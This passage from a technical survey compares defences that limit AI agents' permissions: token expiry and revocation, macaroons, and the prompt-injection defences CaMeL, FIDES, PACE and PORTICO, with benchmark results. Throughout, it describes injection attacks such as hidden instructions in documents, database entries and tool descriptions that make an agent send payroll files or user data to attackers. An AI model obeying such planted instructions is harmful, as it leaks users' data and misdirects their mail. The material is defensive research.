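A crash can therefore delay a change but can't leave a working machine treating an outdated copy as current. Short leases keep the delay small, and the analysis and experiments in *Leases* support terms of about ten seconds. The method assumes that the machines' clocks nearly agree.

The `ttlMs` field in MCP resembles a lease, but the server may change its tool list before the time runs out. Under a real lease, the mail vendor that installed archiving code at 10:02 would have had to wait until 10:05, when the client's copy of the definition expired. The report sent at 10:03 would have gone through the code the user had approved.

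An access token also ends without any message to its holder, but the issuer may want to end it sooner. The possible ways to end a grant depend on different things:

| What ends the grant | What the verifier needs | What happens if messages stop |
|---|---|---|
| An expiry time | A correct clock | The grant ends on time |
| An event, such as "report sent" | A reliable signal of the event | The grant stays open |
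| An entry on a revocation list | A recent copy of the list | The grant stays open unless the verifier rejects old lists |
| The issuer's answer to a query on every call | A connection to the issuer | The verifier must refuse the call or accept it unchecked |

Santos-Grueiro's design closes grants when a task ends, because only an event can match the length of a task exactly. A designer can add an expiry time in case the event never happens, so that the grant ends at whichever comes first. Macaroons allow this combination. A limit in a macaroon can require a second macaroon, called a discharge, from another service, such as one that records whether the task is still open.

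Revocation lists are for unplanned events, such as theft. MDWiki's *Macaroons (computer science)* says that an issuer can either invalidate all macaroons at once through the secret key or blacklist individual ones. If the mail provider used one key for all its customers, replacing that key would cut off everybody. With a separate key for each account, the provider could cancel everything one user had granted without affecting the others.

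### The longest delay after revocation

Suppose the user withdraws the agent's right to send mail just after the issuer has created a token. How long can the agent go on sending? If expiry is the only thing that stops it, the answer depends on three quantities:

- *L*, the token's lifetime
- *c*, the most by which the verifier's clock can run behind the issuer's, plus any extra time the verifier allows
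- *d*, the longest time between the verifier's last check of the token and the moment the call takes effect

The verifier accepts the token until its own clock shows the expiry time, which can be as late as *L* + *c* after the token was new. A call that passes the check at that moment takes effect up to *d* later. The longest delay is therefore

*W* = *L* + *c* + *d*.

For a token that lasts ten minutes, with a clock error of one minute and calls that take up to 30 seconds, *W* is 11 minutes and 30 seconds. For a 30-day token, *W* is 30 days and 90 seconds.

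Now suppose the issuer also publishes a revocation list. Let *p* be the time it needs to publish an entry and *r* the interval between the verifier's downloads. Expiry still applies if the list is slow, so the longest delay becomes

*W* = min(*p* + *r*, *L* + *c*) + *d*.

If publication takes 30 seconds and the verifier downloads the list every five minutes, the delay is six minutes for both tokens. A 30-day token with a working list stops sooner than a ten-minute token without one. But if the downloads fail and the verifier keeps using its old list, the delay for the 30-day token returns to 30 days.

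Both formulas assume that the agent can't get another token. The standard for bearer tokens allows a client whose token has expired or been revoked to request a new one and try again, and a host may well do this automatically. If the issuer revokes the access token but not the refresh token, the agent can continue indefinitely.

Token exchange can also lengthen the delay. Jones and colleagues state that an exchange doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one, and that revoking the first doesn't generally revoke the second. Suppose each token lasts an hour and the mail server exchanges the user's token in its last second. The second token works for another hour, so the right can survive for about two hours after the user withdraws it. A second exchange could add another hour. The authorization server can prevent this by never letting the new token outlast the old one. A copy of a macaroon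 can't outlast the original, because nobody can remove the original expiry time.

A call in progress matters little when it sends a single email. But if a server checks a ten-minute token once and then spends 20 minutes sending the report to 2,000 addresses, *d* is twice the token's lifetime. Checking again before each message reduces *d* to the time one message takes.

Clock error also matters more as lifetimes get shorter. A verifier whose clock is ten minutes slow doubles the life of a ten-minute token, but the same error barely affects a 30-day token. A server can check the age of a DPoP proof without relying on the client's clock. It gives the client a value containing the server's time, the client includes that value in the proof, and the server compares it with its own clock when the proof arrives.

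### The cost of short lifetimes

If a thief is equally likely to steal a token at any point in its lifetime, the stolen token will remain valid for half that lifetime on average. The table compares this average with the number of tokens an agent needs to hold a valid one throughout an eight-hour working day, replacing each when it expires.

| Lifetime | Average time left after a theft | Tokens per eight-hour day |
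|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | One lasts for 30 days |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 1 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 48 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 480 |

For lifetimes of eight hours or less, the thief's time multiplied by the number of tokens is always four hours, so halving the thief's time doubles the number of tokens. The best lifetime depends on the overhead of each new token and on how much damage a thief can do per minute. A program can send thousands of emails in five minutes, so limiting a token to one message may protect the user more than shortening its lifetime further.

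An agent that rarely sends mail can avoid most of the overhead by requesting a token only when it needs one. If it sends five emails a day, it needs five ten-minute tokens instead of 48. Either way, software has to issue the tokens without asking the user each time, under an approval that lasts longer than any of them.

The averages are for a thief who gets one token at a random moment. A thief who can choose the moment will take a new token and can use it for the full ten minutes. One who can keep reading the host's memory can take each replacement as it arrives, and one who steals a refresh token, as in the Drift case, can request replacements himself.

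Short lifetimes limit a thief's access even if nobody notices the theft. In the Drift case, the main revocation came twelve days after the first known misuse. If the issuer revoked every stolen 30-day token twelve days after the theft, the thief's average access would fall only from 15 days to 9.6, because many of the tokens would already have expired. A ten-minute token would have expired long before anyone investigated.

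### When the issuer is unavailable

Short-lived tokens make the agent depend more heavily on the issuer. If the issuer fails for an hour at a random moment, an agent with ten-minute tokens can work for another five minutes on average and then has to stop for the remaining 55. An agent with eight-hour tokens has a seven in eight chance that its token will outlast the failure.

The agent can replace each ten-minute token after five minutes, so that it always has at least five minutes left when a failure begins. This doubles the number of tokens to 96 a day. It also gives a thief more time, because each token still works for five minutes after the agent stops using it. A token stolen while the agent is using it works for another 7.5 minutes on average.

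A verifier could instead accept expired tokens while the issuer is down, but an attacker who holds an old token and can block the connection to the issuer could then keep using it. Refusing the calls delays the user's work but doesn't let a withdrawn right continue. Gray and Cheriton made the same choice for leases. A verifier that checks every call with the issuer has to choose between accepting and refusing calls as soon as the connection fails.

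Macaroons reduce the problem because the host can derive short-lived ones from a longer-lived one. It could hold a macaroon that lasts all day and derive a ten-minute copy for each email, instead of contacting an issuer 48 times. The mail server would receive only the short-lived copies. The host would still need to protect the day-long macaroon, which would have half a day left, on average, when stolen.

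### Harmful calls within the limits

An agent can make a wrong call with a token that is valid, narrow and only a minute old. Suppose the hidden sentence in the contractor's report is an instruction to attach the company's payroll file. At 10:04 the agent calls the approved mail tool to send the auditor one message with the file attached. The macaroon permits this call, and a DPoP proof would also be valid, because the user's own host would have signed it.

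The host could prevent this particular call by adding the hash of the quarterly report as a further limit, but only if it knows, before the agent starts reading, which file the user means. If the user had asked the agent to send the auditor whatever documents the contractor's report refers to, the host could not have specified the attachment in advance. It would have to judge the agent's choice later, and the token doesn't record whether that choice came from the user's request or from the contractor's hidden sentence.

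## Tracking where a call's instructions and arguments came from

When an agent looks up a recipient for the user, its token for sending mail doesn't show who chose the address. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the quarterly report to the auditor named in a contractor's cover note. The contractor wrote the note and can put his own address in it. The report would then go to him, even though the mail tool is genuine and the permission to send mail is valid. Several research groups have built systems that record the source of each value and check the record before a call runs.

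### CaMeL's fixed plan and labelled values

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years in which he had seen alarmingly little progress. It develops his earlier idea of using two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describe the procedure:

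1. The planner reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It sees no documents, web pages or tool results.
2. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables that the planner never reads.
4. If the plan requires something from a text, such as an address, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model can't call tools, and its answer goes into another variable.
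5. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. It also tracks which values went into which others.
6. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

(CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but a label only describes a value and gives nobody a right to act.)

For the cover note, the plan might look like this:

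```
note    = read_file("cover_note.txt")
report  = read_file("quarterly_report.pdf")
address = quarantined_model("Find the auditor's address", note)
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

A hidden sentence in the note can't add a fifth line that sends the payroll file, because the planner finished the program before anything opened the note. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs, but only among branches that the planner wrote.

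The fixed plan doesn't protect the address. The contractor can write a false address in the note, or a hidden instruction can make the quarantined model return one. But the label on `address` lists the cover note as a source, so a policy that accepts recipients only from the user's request or her address book would block the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also gives an altered recipient address as an example of an attack that the labels stop. A second policy could check that the recipient is allowed to read the report.

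If the user had typed the auditor's address herself, the plan would contain it as fixed text and the first policy would allow the call. But that policy also blocks the call when a legitimate cover note supplies the correct address, because the address gets the same label whether or not the note is legitimate.

### CaMeL on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. Combining the tasks with attacks gives 629 test cases. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both CaMeL and an undefended agent on AgentDojo. The attack rates in the table are for the most successful of three kinds of attack.

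| Model | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 62.6% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100.0% | 36.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports another run, in which none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, and *SecureClaw*'s own system completed 59.

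Zero successful attacks in one run are hard to reconcile with a success rate of 28 to 36 per cent in the other. The two groups may have configured CaMeL differently, since its protection depends on which policies the operator turns on. Both also tested it as a competitor to their own design, and the *SecureClaw* run connected it to the benchmark through adapters. In the results of Li and colleagues, five of CaMeL's figures for Qwen on another benchmark, PASB, are identical to those of an unrelated defence on a third benchmark, which looks like a copying error. The exact attack rates are therefore uncertain, but in both runs CaMeL completed clearly fewer tasks than the testing group's own system.

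### Instructions that pass between agents

CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents working together, each protected by CaMeL but with no data policies. A user asked the first agent, the orchestrator, to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The orchestrator got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also send the data to an outside address.

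The first two agents kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its message to the notification agent. That agent treats any message from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its planner followed the instruction and added an email to the outside address. A policy on recipients might not have helped, because the address came in a trusted request.

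The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels so that the second planner never reads the data. In their multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The demonstrated attack exposes a real gap in the guarantee, although the benchmark rarely triggered it. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the loss was smaller for more capable models.

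### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Its planner chooses one call at a time and can take earlier results into account, so it does not have to write the whole plan in advance.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and combining trusted with untrusted data produces untrusted data. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and when two pieces are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. If the user and the auditor may read the report, and the user and the contractor may read the note, only the user may read a text that combines them.

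The software checks two main policies before a call:

- A call with serious consequences may run only if trusted data alone led to it.
- A call may send data only to people who are permitted to read it.

In an ordinary agent, every tool result goes into the conversation that the model reads before its next step. One untrusted email therefore makes the whole conversation untrusted, along with every later call the model proposes. This effect, label spread, occurs because the software can't determine which sentence influenced the model and must allow for the possibility that any of them did.

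FIDES limits the spread of untrusted data by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planner only their names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model summarise it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL and FIDES both keep the planner's context free of untrusted data in this way, which allows more flexible rules. For example, a mail policy can require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted attachment.

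Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed misjudged cases, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies turned off, and none against either system with policies on. Some of the misjudged cases were attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful even though a policy had blocked the call. The same kind of error could also explain some of the successful attacks against CaMeL.

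The zero depends partly on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but an operator in ordinary use does not know in advance which fields attacks will use.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it. The last row gives the share of tasks in which the planner has to see the data before it can choose its next step.

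| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Tasks that depend on the data | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

Averaged over the four settings, the policies cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84 to 42 per cent, and FIDES reached 50 per cent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. The basic agent did better in travel because the policies allow many travel tools to run even after the agent has read untrusted data.

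Many of the failures in banking were intended. In several tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a payment. Once the planner has read the file, its context is untrusted and the policy blocks the payment. A better model can't solve this, because a genuine file and a forged one have the same label. Other failures came from the model itself. In one Slack task, it requested an unneeded list of channels, which made its context untrusted.

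### Exceptions to label spread

To complete more of these tasks, the software has to let some information through. Declassification removes a restriction on who may read something, and endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose.

FIDES can do this by restricting the form of the quarantined model's answer. If the planner needs to know only whether an email contains a meeting request, the quarantined model must answer yes or no, and the planner reads only that answer. An attacker may make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. In the mail example, the quarantined model could be limited to choosing an entry from the user's address book. The contractor could then make the agent pick the wrong entry but not introduce a new address. Each further question gives an attacker more influence, since ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 combinations. Costa and colleagues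 left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo test because most of its tasks didn't need them, so the results don't show how many blocked tasks this method would recover.

Another method identifies the messages that influenced the model, regenerates the answer from those messages alone, and gives the new answer only their labels. An operator could also mark a document as trusted after a detector finds no prompt injection in it, but Costa and colleagues warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

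The software can also ask the user to approve a call. RTBAS, another system that uses labels, does this when its automatic checks can't establish that the call is safe. In the cover note example, the user would see the address and its source and decide whether to send the report. The protection then depends on her attention, and frequent requests may make her less attentive.

### PACE's attacker and the limits of checks at admission

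PACE, short for Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement, checks both where data came from and what the user authorised. Li and colleagues assume a stronger attacker than CaMeL and FIDES do, since both treat tool descriptions as trusted. This attacker can write a tool description, an MCP schema or a skill (a reusable package of instructions), as well as any untrusted text that the agent reads, and can adapt after seeing how the defence responds. The attack succeeds if the agent takes an irreversible action that nobody requested or reveals a secret. The defender can inspect, change or block calls but can't retrain the model or look inside a tool.

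Li and colleagues first ask whether a check at admission, before anyone uses the tool, could make later checks unnecessary. Imagine two mail skills with identical code that sends whatever text the model supplies. One skill's instructions describe a fixed template, while the other's tell the model to copy a password into the message. Their theorem has two conditions:

- C1: the review reaches the same judgement on a safe version and a leaking one.
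- C2: the attacker can create a situation in which the leaking version reveals more about the secret than a set limit allows.

If both hold, a sound review can't exempt either version from run-time checks. Both versions get the same judgement, so exempting the safe one would also exempt the leaking one. The theorem doesn't apply to a reviewer who reads the instructions and notices the password. Li and colleagues also prove that an exemption can be safe when the secret can't affect what the tool sends or the inputs it receives.

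### How PACE decides on a call

PACE handles each call in four phases:

1. Propose: the host freezes the arguments and adds the call to a graph of where data has gone. It also lists the call's effects. Separate software turns the user's authenticated request into a permission with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget, expiry and delegation. Text from the model can't extend it.
2. Cut and certify: one check looks for paths in the graph from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect and works out how to cut them. Another compares the effects with the permission, using nine conditions.
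3. Enforce: the host blocks, changes or allows the call.
4. Finalize: the host records what happened and labels the results for the next call.

In the mail example, the graph contains a path from the cover note through the address and the call to the sent message. For each link *e*, the tool's adapter lists the actions it can perform, Impl(*e*), and the operator lists those that really break the link, Sev(*e*). The binding rule chooses the cheapest action *a* that is on both lists:

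*β*(*e*) = arg min cost(*a*, *e*), for *a* in Sev(*e*) ∩ Impl(*e*).

If no action is on both lists, *β*(*e*) = ⊥, which means that PACE can't cut the link. The capacity function then gives the price of each cut:

*κ*(*e*) = cost(*β*(*e*), *e*) if *e* belongs to the proposed call and *β*(*e*) ≠ ⊥; otherwise *κ*(*e*) = ∞.

Links from past calls have infinite capacity because nobody can undo those calls. PACE looks for the set of links with the lowest total capacity whose removal breaks every unsafe path. Li and colleagues prove that there are only two candidates: blocking the call, or cutting every argument that untrusted or secret data has reached. If blocking removes 5 units of capacity and replacing the address removes 2, PACE would replace the address. But the operator may list replacement as an option only if the call would have happened whatever the address was. This is rarely certain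 when a model chose the call, so PACE usually blocks the call.

The decision rule applies the first line that fits:

| Rule | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The schema doesn't define the operation or an argument | Refuse |
| R2 | All effects are reversible, temporary and stay inside the system | Allow |
| R3 | The call has outside authorisation, no secret influenced it, and it meets all nine conditions | Allow |
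| R4 | The effects fail the check against the permission | Refuse |
| R5 | No possible cut exists, or its actions conflict | Refuse |
| R6 | The changed call would have unauthorised effects | Refuse |
| – | None of the above | Apply the cut, if one is needed |

PACE has two versions. The main proofs cover PACE-C, which omits R2 and R3. Li and colleagues tested PACE-P, which includes them. PACE-P can also restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it, and it can repair a call without checking the result under R6.

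### What the proofs establish

For PACE-C, Li and colleagues prove that the chosen cut breaks every unsafe path in the graph and that an accepted call's effects are within the user's permission. They then prove that a real chain of influence can't reach an unsafe effect through the call, provided that five conditions hold:

- H1: the graph contains every step of the chain before the call goes out.
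- H2: every relevant effect passes through PACE.
- H3: the labels for secrets, untrusted sources and unsafe effects are complete.
- H4: the chosen actions really break the links.
- H5: nothing relevant changes between the decision and the call.

When PACE runs on several machines, H5 requires nine more assumptions. The cryptographic assumptions, A1 to A3, are unforgeable authentication codes, a hash without known collisions, and unambiguous encoding. A4 to A6 require unique identifiers for each attempt, updates that happen in a single step, and records that nobody can roll back. A7 and A8 require a log that survives crashes and an executor that checks everything before it sends anything. A9 requires that no outside event change the data unnoticed. The tested software doesn't include this multi-machine protocol.

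The effect check also assumes that the software has correctly translated the user's request into a permission. Even then, the proofs don't cover some cases. PACE may not recognise a secret that the model has paraphrased, and the graph doesn't show calls that a tool makes internally. The `postmark-mcp` server added the blind copy internally, so PACE would have detected only an ordinary message to the intended recipient.

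### Results for PACE

Li and colleagues compared PACE-P, on eight benchmarks and three models, with an undefended agent and with other defences, including CaMeL, FIDES, permission rules, detectors and special prompts. In 79 comparisons of attack success rates, PACE-P had the lowest rate in 62, tied for the lowest in 14 and did worse than another defence in 3. On AgentDojo, the most successful kind of attack worked in 0.0 per cent of cases with Qwen, 5.1 per cent with DeepSeek and 8.1 per cent with gpt-5.6-luna. On each full benchmark, PACE-P's task completion rate was at most three percentage points below the undefended agent's.

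They also had a language model rewrite failed attacks, with up to 50 attempts per case. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE-P. With only 30 cases, a true success rate against PACE-P of up to about 11 per cent is still plausible. All 30 attacks had goals outside the user's permission, but only 375 of AgentDojo's 629 cases do. The test therefore did not show how well PACE-P resists an adaptive attacker whose goal the permission allows.

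Li and colleagues tested which parts of PACE matter by turning them on and off in 1,167 cases run with Qwen. The third part, boundary adaptation, adjusts calls at the point of execution. PASB tests personal assistants, AgentDyn covers shopping, GitHub and daily life, and MCPTox uses poisoned tool descriptions. Results are percentages.

| Active parts | AgentDojo attacks | PASB attacks | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn tasks | MCPTox refusals |
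|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 41.4 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Path check | 0.0 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| Effect check | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.6 | 36.7 | 99.3 |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3 | 41.4 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 0.8 |
| Effect check and boundary adaptation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 31.7 | 1.6 |
| All three | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.2 | 33.3 | 2.3 |

The path check, which tracks where data came from, stopped the AgentDojo attacks but also most of the legitimate work. Adding it to the other two parts lowered the attack rate on only one benchmark, a set of 24 web tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the full combination has no demonstrated security benefit of its own. Most of the protection came from comparing effects with what the user had permitted.

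Label spread probably caused the lost work. On AgentDyn, the path check proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 calls, or 88 per cent. The agent could complete tasks there only because PACE-P restored blocked calls that the effect check had accepted. A restored call loses the proven separation from untrusted data, so PACE-P doesn't have the full guarantee of PACE-C. Even with restored calls, the agent with PACE-P completed half as many of these AgentDyn tasks as the undefended agent. The three-point limit for the full benchmarks therefore doesn't hold for every selection of tasks.

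### Wrong labels, bypasses and weak policies

CaMeL, FIDES and PACE all depend on correct labels. If the user saves the contractor's cover note in a folder that the host treats as her own work, the false address counts as trusted and the mail goes out. A poisoned tool description causes the same problem in CaMeL and FIDES, because their planners read it as trusted text. So these systems also need a way to verify the tool itself, such as a pinned or signed definition.

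Labels also can't stop a call that bypasses the reference monitor. Even if the labels are right and every call passes through the monitor, the policy can be wrong. A rule that allows any recipient in the address book would let the report go to the contractor if he is listed there. An operator using FIDES might also allow untrusted text in message bodies so that the agent can send summaries. A hidden instruction could then make the quarantined model leave a loss out of its summary of the quarterly report, and the auditor would receive the false summary from the right sender at the right address.

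Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, under which a call can't copy secret data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Which calls the agent makes may still reveal something to an observer. If the agent emails the auditor only when the report shows a loss, anyone who sees that an email was sent learns about the loss without reading the email. To prevent this, FIDES would have to block almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

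## Experiments with permissions revoked when a subtask ends

An expiry time ends a permission at a fixed moment, whether or not the agent has finished its work. Software could instead revoke the permission when the work ends, but researchers have rarely tried this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them as circumstances change.

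One exception is PORTICO, the reference monitor for coding agents in Santos-Grueiro's timeout example. He compared it with a copy that issues the same grants but never revokes them.

### A temporary permission for one file

In the example, a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`.

1. At the start, the agent can use only `src/api.py`, the tests for that file and the command that runs them.
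2. The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. PORTICO refuses, because the task never requires that note.
3. The agent asks for access to `src/serialization.py`. The rules for this task permit that on request, so PORTICO issues a grant. This doesn't open the file yet, but on its next turn the agent sees new handles for reading and editing it.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through these handles.
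5. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handles from the agent's options.
6. The agent tries the old handle again, and PORTICO refuses.

Each handle refers to a record that PORTICO keeps out of the agent's reach. The record lists the task, the file, the permitted action and the epoch, which is one period of access from grant to closure. After closure, the agent may still remember the name `src/serialization.py`, but it can't access the file with the name alone.

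The agent would read the packaging note and the serialization file with the same tool, so a rule about tools would treat both requests the same way.

### The contract and the events that end a grant

PORTICO takes its rules from a task contract, which somebody has to write before the agent starts. PORTICO translates the contract into four parts:

- The initial permissions cover what the agent can do from the start.
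- Grant rules define what it may request later, and in which phase of the task.
- Closure rules define which events end each grant.
- Global denials apply throughout. They cover, for example, credential files, undeclared network addresses and `git push`, the command that publishes code.

A tool catalogue maps each call to the files it touches and the effects it has. Shell commands are difficult to map because one command can both read several files and contact a server. If PORTICO can't classify a command, it refuses the command or requires explicit approval.

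Only trusted events can open, close or renew a grant. In the timeout example, the grant ends when the tests pass, when the subtask is complete or when the current phase ends. PORTICO accepts test results only from tests it launched. Updates about subtasks and phases must come from the software that runs the workflow, and a person must log in before approving or revoking anything. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO logs the sentence but does not change any grants.

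Once a grant has closed, the agent needs a new trusted event, such as the next phase or a person's approval, to get the same access again. The agent can request a grant, but its stated reasons don't count as evidence for one, because the model reads text written by strangers. An instruction hidden in that text could make it claim that a new subtask had begun, so that a closed file would open again.

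The agent can still influence some trusted events indirectly. For example, because it edits the code under test, it can keep the tests from passing, which leaves the grant open until another closure rule applies.

### No stale use

Santos-Grueiro states the central property in terms of single capabilities. A capability is a pair *α* = (*β*, *κ*). The first part, *β*, describes an action, such as editing `src/serialization.py` in the current phase. The second, *κ*, identifies the grant and the handle that permit it. Let *V*ₜ be the set of capabilities that the agent can use at turn *t*, and let *c* be the first turn after PORTICO has processed the event that closes the grant behind *α*. Then

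*α* ∉ *V*ₜ for all *t* ≥ *c*.

A closed grant never supports an action again, even if the agent tries an old handle. The same action *β* can become available again only as part of a new capability (*β*, *κ*′) with a new grant.

The proof is by induction over the agent's requests. Before the first request, no grant has closed, so nothing can be stale. Suppose the property has held up to some turn. Before PORTICO processes the next request, it reads all new trusted events, deletes the closed grants from its records and recomputes *V* from the initial permissions and the remaining grants, so closed grants contribute nothing to *V*. PORTICO then allows a call that is in *V*, refuses the request or issues a new grant with a new identifier. None of these steps can restore an old handle, so the property also holds at the next turn.

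The argument assumes that every call passes through PORTICO, that the catalogue describes calls correctly and that nothing else can change the record of grants. It also relies on PORTICO handling one request at a time.

### A call in progress at closure

Suppose the agent asks for two things at once, a run of the tests and another edit of `src/serialization.py`. PORTICO checks the edit while the grant is open. The tests then pass and the grant closes, but the edit reaches the disk a moment later. With one call and one closure, three orders are possible:

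| Order of events | If PORTICO checks only at the start | If the check and the edit are a single step |
|---|---|---|
| Closure, check, edit | Refused | Refused |
| Check, closure, edit | The edit takes effect after closure | Refused |
| Check, edit, closure | Legitimate edit | Legitimate edit |

The race could not occur in the experiments, because the test software put all requests in a queue. Santos-Grueiro requires systems that run calls in parallel either to process the closure before the edit takes effect or to check the handle again immediately before the edit. A second check leaves less time for the race, but the grant can still close between that check and the edit.

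*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a follow-up, therefore requires the service that makes the change to check the permission and make the change in one indivisible step. A database can do this with a transaction that covers both the grant and the new data. Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a proof checker, to verify that under this requirement every recorded change had a valid permission when it took effect. The proof assumes that no change bypasses the service. The paper also gives counterexamples in which dropping one of the conditions lets an unauthorised change through.

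When the approval and the data are on different services, checking the approval and changing the data can't be one indivisible step. The approval service can instead issue a single-use reservation for one exact change, which expires after time *τ*. If each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time, the change happens at most *τ* + 2*ε* after the reservation was issued. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, that is 11 seconds. If the user revokes the approval in the meantime, the reservation still works until it expires, much like a lease on a file.

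### Two comparison systems

Santos-Grueiro gave the non-revoking copy the same initial permissions and had it issue the same grants at the same turns, so any difference after a subtask closes must come from revocation.

A second comparison system revokes grants just as PORTICO does and applies the same rules to every call. But throughout the task it shows the agent a broad list of actions, including some the system would refuse. PORTICO shows only the actions currently available, along with options for requesting more. This comparison isolates the effect of what the planner sees.

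Most of the experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a coding model. The first test of revocation compared PORTICO with a copy of it that did not revoke permissions. The agent received temporary access to a file, finished the subtask and later tried to read the file again. Both systems completed the task in all 10 runs and made the same decisions before the subtask ended. PORTICO then refused all 10 later reads, while the copy allowed all 10.

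A second read is a rather mild form of stale use, because the file's contents may still be in the agent's context. The other tests therefore used actions that change something or send something out:

| Test after closure | PORTICO | Non-revoking copy | All options visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden writes in prepared sequences of calls | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Not in this test |
| Stale effects with a scripted agent | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
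| Stale effects with Qwen3-Coder | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The last two tests each contained two file changes, two changes to the project's version history or settings, and two attempts to contact a server. In the test with a live model, the researcher set up the handle in advance. The model used it once for legitimate work and then received a malicious instruction to use it again. All three systems allowed the legitimate use in every case.

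The large differences follow almost directly from the designs, since a system that never closes a grant will keep accepting its handle. The experiment confirms that PORTICO's code enforces the rule and that revocation didn't disturb the work before closure. It doesn't measure how often agents try to use a stale handle when the test isn't set up to make them do so.

The evidence doesn't establish that hiding unavailable actions makes an agent try fewer of them. In 20 runs of four tasks, PORTICO, which hides them, blocked 67 forbidden proposals, and the system that showed every action blocked 84. Neither let a forbidden action through, and each completed only 5 of the 20 runs. The 17 extra proposals all came from failed runs on three of the four tasks. In eight further episodes, however, PORTICO blocked more proposals than the other system, 48 compared with 39.

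Weakening the rules had a larger effect than making all options visible. A third system also showed all options and rejected old handles, but it checked neighbouring files only coarsely. It completed all 20 runs, but 5 of them violated the contract and produced ten forbidden effects in total.

### Completed tasks and early closure

Santos-Grueiro also compared PORTICO with common ways of restricting coding agents. Suite A gives the agent 17 opportunities to take unsafe actions. Suite B has 37 coding tasks, many of which need files outside the initial permissions, and Suite C surrounds 14 legitimate tasks with hostile or irrelevant text. Every task ran five times under each system. The figures are percentages of runs.

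| | Full access | Fixed allowlist | Sandbox | PORTICO without grants | PORTICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A: forbidden effects | 100 | 82 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Suite B: completed | 97 | 97 | 97 | 21 | 87 |
| Suite B: stayed in scope | 92 | 92 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Suite C: completed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Suite C: stayed in scope | 69 | 70 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

Without temporary grants, PORTICO was safe but nearly useless on Suite B. Grants recovered most of the lost work, but PORTICO completed only 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for the fixed allowlist. Some unfinished runs needed a file that the contract had no option to request, or a wider grant than the contract offered. In others, PORTICO blocked harmless files near hostile text, or the model behaved erratically.

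The zeros for forbidden effects should be read with caution because PORTICO and the scoring program used the same contract to decide what was forbidden. If someone writing a contract forgot to forbid access to a dangerous file, PORTICO would allow it and still get a perfect score. The tests of stale effects are better in this respect because their scoring rules were in a separate file that PORTICO never read.

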